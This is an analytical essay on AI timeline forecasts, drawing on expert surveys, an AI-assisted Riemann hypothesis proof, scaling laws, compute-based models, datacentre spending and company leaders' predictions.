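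If this habit alone determined the answers, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys, whereas the dates would not have moved at all if respondents had held firm forecasts and learned nothing new. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between those two outcomes. The HLMI date moved one year earlier over the same period, so this habit doesn't explain every answer.

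Another reason to be wary of the six-six result is that, in 2023, a milestone respondents had predicted for 2050 could count in the score only if it had arrived early. The 2016 respondents gave their most distant dates for mathematics: 2051 for matching the top students in the Putnam competition, and 2066 for proving new theorems good enough for leading journals. The 2022 respondents brought these forward to 2027 and 2037, the two largest changes on the list. If the 2016 respondents were badly wrong about mathematics, Alexander could not yet have seen it in 2023.

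### The famous maths problem that AI was expected to solve in about 2054

Grace's team ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, and AI Impacts released the results in September 2026. The median predicted date for AI solving a long-standing maths problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The survey's examples of such problems included the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize.

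The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the seven. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof took just under two years instead of the roughly thirty that respondents had expected.

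Whether the proof fully meets the survey's test is less clear. In the 2023 wording, the AI receives a list of long-standing problems and must "solve one without more input from humans". On a strict reading, the proof fails this test because Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way, until, as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

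But the survey asked when the task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides the Riemann hypothesis. It also seems to have solved another Millennium problem that September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although formal validation of that result could take several years. A strict judge could still refuse to count the Riemann proof because it involved some human guidance, but 2054 would be about right only if AI needed another 28 years to manage without that guidance.

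The size of the miss depends on how much probability the respondents gave to an early success, which a median alone does not reveal. Suppose, for illustration, that their forecast gave the same chance of success in each year until it happened. For a total of 50% over thirty years, the chance in any one year is

1 − 0.5^(1/30) ≈ 2.3%

This comes to about 4.5% over two years. If the proof counts, the Brier score is (0.045 − 1)² ≈ 0.91, close to the worst possible score of 1. Todd's estimate of a 7% chance by December 2027 scores slightly better, at 0.86, and he calls it "woefully off".

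One surprise with a 1-in-22 chance could be bad luck. Luck is a less likely explanation after the 2022 survey, in which researchers gave each of eight milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as it did.

Respondents to the 2023 survey misjudged mathematics because AI had been better at language than at difficult maths, and they expected this to continue. They thought AI would write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved a long-standing maths problem. Some evidence against that view already existed by December 2024. Grace and colleagues mention that DeepMind's AlphaProof had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer.

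Todd made a related mistake in thinking there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how unpredictable insight is. The survey supports them on that point, but the insight came decades early, whereas sceptics usually have delays in mind.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

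About 15% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 responded, and critics worry that they were unusually interested in AI's future. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that this rate is normal or better for a survey of this size, and that another large survey of AI researchers got only 4%. Her team paid respondents $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people without strong views would also take part.

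The team also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who did not, and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents. Researchers in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others. If the lower response rate in Asia biased the predicted date, it probably made it too late.

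The shortage of industry researchers could matter too. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of staff at Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff see more of the technology, but the job may also attract optimists, as AGI research may. Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they checked had no significant link with HLMI dates, so adding industry researchers might not change the dates much.

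Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This is good evidence against the charge that enthusiasts dominated the survey, but it also means that few of the forecasts came from people who had studied the question closely. Respondents took a median of about 16 minutes to complete the whole survey. First impressions like these would be easy to sway with the wording of the questions.

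Averaging many rough guesses can produce a good forecast if the errors cancel out. But when most people make the same mistake, as the 2022 respondents did about what AI would soon be able to do, a larger sample doesn't correct it. Grace says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. She defends collecting them because policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than one official's unstated guess.

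Survey results also go out of date quickly. The December 2024 results were 21 months old when AI Impacts released them. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still used the 2047 date from October 2023 as the latest from a large expert survey. Smaller panels can report faster, and the panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answered in spring 2026.

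Sarma and colleagues place more weight on the direction of movement than on any date. Over about five years, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved towards earlier arrival, and they argue that this agreement across independent methods makes the trend stronger evidence. But the methods are only partly independent, because survey respondents, market traders and the people who choose a model's inputs all watched ChatGPT arrive and read much of the same commentary. A shared overreaction would have moved all three together. For the surveys, at least, the evidence since 2022 suggests that researchers did not overreact. ChatGPT reached five milestones years earlier than they had expected, and even after the 2023 shift they predicted that the famous maths problem would be solved decades later than it was.

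## Bigger datacentres as a reason to expect superintelligence soon

The surveys mostly collected first impressions. People who expect superintelligence soon because of new datacentres have a more specific argument:

1. More chips let a company use more computation to train a model.
2. More training compute lowers the model's prediction error, meaning how badly it guesses the next word of text it has not seen.
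3. Models with lower error have more general ability.
4. Enough general ability leads to superintelligence.

Moravec and Kurzweil had to allow time for people to write the software once the hardware existed. In forecasts based on datacentre growth, training replaces most of that programming, so the predicted date depends mainly on how fast companies can build datacentres.

### What the chips are for

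Companies use only part of their datacentres to train the next model. They also need chips to test ideas on many smaller models and to run finished models, which is called inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $2 billion on inference. Most of the rest went on experiments and other research, and only a minority on the final training of released models. A company can therefore double its chips without doubling its largest training run.

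That may be what happened in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo called their uncertainty "extremely wide" because so little about training compute is public.

The other uses still matter. Researchers use experiments to find better training methods, and inference lets a model reason at length before it answers. Reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward what works, also uses inference. So a new datacentre can speed up progress even if nobody uses it for a record-breaking training run, but then the argument no longer relies on step 2.

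### How far more computing lowers the error

A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

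Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the finished model's loss.
- E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because what people write is never fully predictable.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
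- D is the number of tokens the model sees in training.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the team estimated from its experiments. The term A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited model, and B/D^β is the extra error from having limited training.

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to use more compute is to increase N and D in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute should pay for a model and a dataset that are each √10, or about 3.2, times as big. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the formula to some of the same team's data and arrives at 0.353 for both α and β. Each error term then shrinks to

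(√10)^(−0.353) ≈ 0.67

of its old size, which removes a third of the error above the floor. The original exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give about 30%.

The table shows the refitted formula applied to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the Hoffmann team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its theory.

| Training compute | Error above the floor | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla's | 0.156 | 2.02 |
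| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 1.97 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.046 | 1.92 |

More compute always helps, but each improvement costs more than the one before. In the table, the last tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss less than half as much as the first, and the training run costs a hundred times as much.

Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, and beat it on a large range of tests despite being a quarter of the size. But this success also shows how provisional such formulas are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published a scaling law which implied that developers with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as big on only 1.8 times as much data. They followed that advice and trained models that were too large for their data.

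The newer formula's predictions also got worse as the gap in compute grew between the smaller runs it was fitted to and the larger runs it predicted, in a test described in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). Forecasts about the next datacentre depend on this kind of extrapolation.

More chips also don't fix a shortage of training text. If the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla had been all the text in the world, making the model larger could have removed at most half of its error above the floor. Developers can stretch the supply by reusing text a few times, choosing it more carefully or having models write more of it.

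### Turning computing power into dates

The formula gives no date for advanced AI, because it does not specify how low the error has to be. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much training would be enough. Her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, works like this:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. The lowest starting point was what a human brain does between birth and adulthood, around 10²⁴ operations. The highest was what all animal nervous systems have done over the course of evolution, around 10⁴¹. The estimates between them came from imagining how long a neural network about as powerful as a brain would have to train.
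2. Lower the requirement each year as algorithms improve. Cotra thought it would halve every two to three years.
3. Estimate how much computation the largest project could afford. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the requirement, and repeat this for all the estimates in step 1, weighting them by plausibility.

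Her median date was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate research would be enough to transform the world, and that it might not need to train on tasks that take very long to complete.

The inputs have also changed. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for more efficient algorithms, so it doubles without any new chips if a new method needs half as many operations for the same result. Under Cotra's assumptions, it would grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given result had been halving about every eight months. Together, these rates would make effective compute grow roughly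 twelvefold a year. If effective compute still had to grow by a factor of a hundred million, that would take twenty years at Cotra's rate and a little over seven at the newer one.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model with a feedback loop. When AI can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, effective compute grows faster, which lets AI do more of that work. His median estimate for when AI could do all cognitive tasks was about 2040. Faster growth in the inputs brings this date forward too, and the feedback loop adds to the effect.

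These dates moved earlier mostly because measured growth was faster than assumed growth, which is a better reason than excitement about a new product. But the requirement in step 1 remains a guess. Crossing the range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ would take 43 years at the old growth rate and 16 at the new one. Developers have already passed the low end without producing transformative AI, and nobody has measured where in the rest of the range the requirement lies.

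The pace of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years. That is slightly less than a doubling each year and well below the usual estimate.

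Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, though, less than a fifty-thousandth of what Gopher took. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this matters because some methods do little for small models and a lot for large ones. In an invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵, so small experiments would miss most of the gain.

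### Is superintelligence always one datacentre away?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that based near-term predictions on datacentre plans. He observed that chips and algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude to effective compute every year. If that continued, the jump from 2023 to 2027 would be about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He thought this made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", with superintelligence likely to follow before the end of the decade. He projected a training cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars in about 2028, and one costing more than a trillion in about 2030.

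In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, joined the heads of OpenAI and Oracle at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American datacentres over four years. Son said that AGI was coming very soon and that superintelligence would follow. Three months earlier he had predicted superintelligence for 2035.

A sceptic could explain such claims without any reference to how AI works. Each generation of datacentre takes years to build, so anyone who ties superintelligence to the next one will always say it is a few years away. When the datacentre opens and superintelligence does not arrive, they can move the prediction to a bigger one.

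New AI hardware does take years to install after it is announced. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts about AI hardware, Nesov expects a large Nvidia system announced for 2027 to be only partly installed in 2028, with most of the installation finished in 2029. Someone who thinks superintelligence requires this system will say today that it is "about three years" away, and can say something similar about the system's successor in 2029.

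But Elon Musk's prediction failed because he overestimated how much ability extra computing would bring, not because the datacentre took too long to build. In 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any one human "around the end of next year". His company xAI installed 100,000 chips in Memphis that year in 122 days. Grok 3, the model xAI trained on them, came out in February 2025 and fell far short of his prediction.

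The explanation also predicts that the wait should stay about the same length, but Cotra's shrank from thirty years to eighteen in two years. It fits people raising money for a datacentre better than it fits people who model the whole trend. Son had an obvious interest in a date that investors would live to see, so his date deserves little weight, but that interest isn't evidence about whether computing power leads to superintelligence.

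Aschenbrenner's argument also makes it harder to postpone the date by pointing to the next datacentre. In his view, a company can go from spending millions on a model to spending hundreds of billions only once, so growth in computing would have to slow after about 2030. If AGI had not arrived by then, it might take much longer.

### The claim that scaling had failed

A month after the Stargate announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that roughly half a trillion dollars had gone into a mistaken idea. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) raised two objections to expecting AGI from more data and chips alone. The first is that predicting words differs from understanding, so a model's prediction error could fall without the model gaining understanding (step 3). The second is that scaling laws are only observed patterns, which may stop holding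 (step 2).

Marcus's main evidence was Grok 3, which still made up facts and made mistakes in basic maths and spelling, even though Musk said it had used 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Marcus also cited OpenAI's admission that it did not yet have GPT-5 and would not reach it just by building larger clusters. He expected models that reason for longer to help for a while in maths and coding, where developers can check answers automatically, but to help much less with open-ended real-world problems.

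Grok 3's mistakes are weak evidence against the scaling law. Even if all the extra compute had gone into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a 15-fold increase would have removed only about a third of the error above the floor, so the law did not imply that the mistakes would disappear. They are stronger evidence against the expectation, which Musk apparently held, that 15 times as much compute would produce something close to AGI.

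It is also hard to show that bigger training runs had failed if hardly anyone had tried one. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess is that GPT-4.5 was still the largest training run in early 2026. Many users found the model disappointing, but its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4's, as the scaling law predicts for a larger model.

### What OpenAI's record shows

Outsiders could say little more than that until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to propose that companies set shared limits on loss as a safety measure. OpenAI measured each model's loss on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the figures, and the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報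 (2026), in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732*, adds the one for an unreleased model. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
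| OpenAI's unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% |

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all the improvement came from GPT-5.3 onwards. When Marcus wrote his article, OpenAI's pretraining really had made little progress for two years.

Pretraining progress then sped up sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra (now at METR, which tests AI models) and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other fits give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the very least, anyone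 who said in 2025 that pretraining had permanently stopped improving was wrong.

Whether the new pace will last depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining and solved the problem around March 2026. In gw's view, OpenAI then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that it had been unable to exploit. If gw is right, the steep fall is mostly catching up and should level off.

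Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less marked than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If so, OpenAI's flat years had more to do with OpenAI than with a limit on scaling, and its sudden acceleration is a poor guide to the whole industry.

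The difference matters a great deal for dates. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach that range at these times:

| Assumed pace | Fall in loss per year | Reaches 0.70 to 0.68 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pace since February 2026 | 0.156 | February to March 2027 |
| The average since GPT-4 | 0.048 | July to December 2027 |
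| The pace before February 2026 | 0.022 | Spring 2028 to spring 2029 |

If gw is right about catching up, the middle row is probably the best guide. It still gives a date within about a year.

Part of the sudden change could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz passes on a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, made after GPT-4, in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is misleading, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. The change in tokens could not easily explain it, since the sharp fall began almost two years later.

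A more serious problem for the argument about datacentres is that the graph shows loss against time. Raschka would like to see it against training compute, since without that we cannot tell how much of the fall came from bigger runs and how much from better methods. The scaling law can't settle this, because nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. Suppose that ten times the effective compute removes 30% of the error above the floor, as it did for Hoffmann and colleagues. The fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.732 would then need the following increase:

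| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | About 40 times |
| 0.6 | About 250 times |
| 0.7 | Nearly 200,000 times |

The same improvement could be fairly ordinary or enormous. A high floor would also leave little to gain from pretraining on this measure, however many datacentres companies build.

### From better prediction to superintelligence

Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but models with similar losses can still differ in ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, whose effects are not measured by pretraining loss.

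The timing doesn't match well either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was almost flat then. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching jump, as Techkoll reports. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra reasoning, so ability can grow while the loss stays flat. This is still a hypothesis, but something like it must be true to explain o3.

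In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much open-weight models, which anyone can download, improve without better pretraining. Among reasoning models with the same loss, ability still rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So about half the progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

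Marcus was right that prediction error is an incomplete measure of what matters, but this supports his conclusion less than he expected because other sources of progress turned out to be large. His suspicion that reasoning models would do best in maths and coding has held up better, since many of their clearest successes are in those fields.

No formula connects a particular loss to a particular ability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. This also applies to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki knows more about OpenAI's models than almost anyone, but no one has yet shown that they can make this kind of prediction reliably.

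Superintelligence could arrive without another large pretraining run. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become a Superhuman AI Researcher through later training alone. Such an AI could then most likely build smarter ones. If they are right, forecasts based on when the next datacentre will be ready may give too late a date.

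The last step, from an AI that can do research to superintelligence, depends heavily on whether better software can substitute for more chips. Researchers call the fastest version a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms and the improved AI finds further improvements, all on the same hardware. Davidson thinks that methods that only work at large scale make this less likely. Past algorithmic progress may have depended on growing compute, and if so it would slow down when the chips stayed the same. He expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their compute changes little in that time. Outsiders can't check this, so he wants the companies to publish the data.

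Even with a fixed number of chips, an AI researcher would need some of them for experiments. Datacentres therefore matter to the argument regardless of the size of any single training run, but nobody can use this to predict a date without knowing how many experiments each improvement takes.

### How long the growth can continue

Spending has risen at least as fast as the people announcing projects in 2025 promised. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital investments in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Together that is up to about $740 billion, compared with the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for the same four companies in 2025. Stargate's planned $500 billion over four years now looks less extraordinary by comparison.

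Money will probably start to limit datacentre growth before long. At the current growth rate, the four companies' spending would rise tenfold in about four years, to over $7 trillion a year, or around a fifth of the American economy. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that construction had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. AI would have to earn enormous sums to support another tenfold increase. It might, since Todd counted $100 billion in annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, but investors would have to believe that revenue will keep growing at such a pace.

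Electricity may be just as hard to obtain. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of what American power stations produce. Chips take years to go from announcement to full installation, as Nesov's example shows, and manufacturers would need new factories to supply many more of them. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute to slow, so they move their projections later.

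These limits affect how a forecast spreads probability across years, as well as the date it gives. If computing power grows very fast until about 2030 and then slows, each year before the slowdown brings more progress towards superintelligence than each year after it. This is another reason for the year a forecaster considers most likely to come well before their median year.

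## Dates given by the heads of AI companies, and a test of Anthropic's

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) give some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. They know about models that their companies have not released, so their forecasts may be better informed than anyone else's. But they also decide how much to spend on datacentres and have to persuade investors to pay for them, which may encourage them to predict early dates.

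The table lists their main forecasts since 2020, along with two goals that OpenAI set for itself.

| When | Who | What would happen | Date given | Wait | By December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Musk | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | By 2025 | Under 5 years | Missed |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | AGI | A few years, maybe within a decade | Up to 10 years | Open |
| March 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | 1 year | Missed |
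| March 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | 5 years | Open |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days" | 6 to 8 years or more | Open |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | 1 to 2 years | Open |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | "A handful of years" | About 5 years | Open |
| January 2025 | Altman | AGI | Before January 2029 | 4 years | Open |
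| January 2025 | Amodei | AI gradually becomes better than people at almost everything | 2027 or 2028 | 2 to 3 years | Open |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | About 2 years | Open |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | 11 months | Met, according to OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | A fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 2½ years | Open |
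| December 2025 | Musk | AGI | Perhaps 2026 | 1 to 2 years | Open |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | 2027 or 2028 at the earliest | 1 to 2 years | Open |
| March 2026 | Musk | AI surpasses human intelligence | About 2029 | 3 years | Open |

### Which dates moved and which held

Both clear misses are Musk's. His 2020 forecast comes from a New York Times interview quoted on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed AI predictions. He posted the two 2024 forecasts together and repeated the nearer one in an interview the following month (Fortune, 2024). In May 2024, a Google product manager asked him how long AGI would take, and Musk replied, "Next year." When Gizmodo (2025) recalled the exchange in December 2025, he was predicting AGI within a couple of years, maybe as soon as 2026.

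Musk named 2025 in both 2020 and 2024, but he lowered the target. In 2020 he predicted that AI would be *vastly* smarter than humans by 2025. In 2024 he predicted that AI would overtake any one person in 2025 and be able to beat everyone at once in 2029. Quartz reports that he meant all humans working together with the help of computers, which is a demanding version of superintelligence. His date for something like ASI had therefore slipped by about four years before 2025 arrived.

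It is harder to tell whether Musk has moved his dates since. In March 2026 he replied to a video claiming that humanity had three years left, saying that AI surpassing human intelligence in about three years sounded right, according to Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026). That is three years later than his forecast of three months earlier if he meant the intelligence of one person, but the same date he gave in 2024 if he meant that of humanity as a whole.

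Amodei's forecasts come closer to staying the same number of years ahead. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Fifteen months later, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be considerably further out. He presented this as a restatement of his earlier forecast, but the earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027.

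An earliest date has to move like this as time passes, because it can't be in the past, so the move is weak evidence that Amodei's central estimate changed. By June 2026 he was more definite, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for only another year or two.

Altman and Hassabis have been vaguer, and their dates have held. In early 2025, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* quoted Hassabis as saying that AI exhibiting "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" was a "handful of years" away. That is well within the decade he had allowed in 2023. Altman reportedly told Donald Trump, shortly before the inauguration, that the industry would deliver AGI during the new presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In public he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", but gave no date.

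OpenAI's research goals are easier to check. When Pachocki, its chief scientist, announced them, he warned that OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, and he said it was the automated research intern he had wanted, according to the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space. This was on time, although Pachocki was judging his own work and "intern" could describe a wide range of abilities.

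Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the same launch that AGI had arrived. If he was right, Altman's promise to Trump came true more than two years early. By Hassabis's definition, AGI hasn't arrived yet, because the best models still lack some abilities that ordinary office workers have. A company can meet an AGI deadline partly by choosing the definition, so it is unwise to count a leader's prediction as correct on the leader's word alone.

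### Do near dates just help to raise money?

Axios argued that "a few years" is a convenient timeframe because it is short enough to excite people but long enough for most of them to forget the promise, so the speaker can make it again.

This describes Musk's record better than the others'. Altman and Hassabis have not had to renew their promises yet, because their dates have not passed. The article also appeared only about two years after ChatGPT, when few of the forecasts it criticised could have failed.

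Musk has a much longer record with self-driving cars. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. Fortune observed that his forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell.

In March 2026 Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric cars, made the same complaint about Musk's AGI forecasts. In November 2025 he was promoting Tesla's eighth-generation AI chip, though he hadn't delivered the self-driving he had promised for the third. In January 2026 he called the design of another chip "almost done", six months after calling it finished. Electrek contrasted his talk of AGI with Tesla's results for 2025, when deliveries fell 9% to 1.63 million cars and annual revenue fell for the first time.

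These are good reasons to discount Musk's dates, but much weaker reasons to think the technology isn't coming. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Driverless taxis arrived years later than Musk had promised, from a different company and only in certain cities. But anyone who had concluded from his record in 2019 that they would never arrive would also have been wrong.

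The same distinction applies to incentives. If a company head would predict AGI soon whether or not it was close, the prediction tells us almost nothing, and we should go back to what we believed before hearing it. We shouldn't believe the opposite. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within three years. Suppose also that an executive who needs money would predict it 90% of the time if it were really that close, and 80% of the time if it were not. After hearing the prediction, the chance should be

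(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

So the prediction is nearly worthless as evidence in favour of AGI, but it isn't evidence against it.

Critics also accuse Amodei of exaggerating AI's power in order to frighten the public and slow down his competitors. The commentator Saanya Ojha rejects this in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

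Amodei's recent actions are some evidence that he means what he says. In November 2026 he called for legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company that wanted only to impress investors would have little reason to delay its next product.

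But sincere people can be wrong. Founding an AI company, like doing AGI research, probably attracts people who already expect powerful AI early. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic on the short-range questions that Todd has scored, but most of their dates for AGI and superintelligence are still untested.

Outsiders can sometimes check what a company head says about the present, even when they can't check a forecast. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that by early November independent evaluators had found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Mowshowitz was frustrated that so many people changed their forecasts only then, although Anthropic and OpenAI had been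 describing the same acceleration for months. In this case, the people who dismissed the companies' claims as marketing had ignored good information.

### What Anthropic predicted in March 2025

Anthropic's forecast is the best one in the table to examine closely, because the company described in some detail what it expected and gave a date that is nearly here. The occasion was a White House request for advice on a national plan for AI. Anthropic had by then expressed the forecast in several ways, with different degrees of confidence:

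- In his October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer.
- In its formal submission of 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
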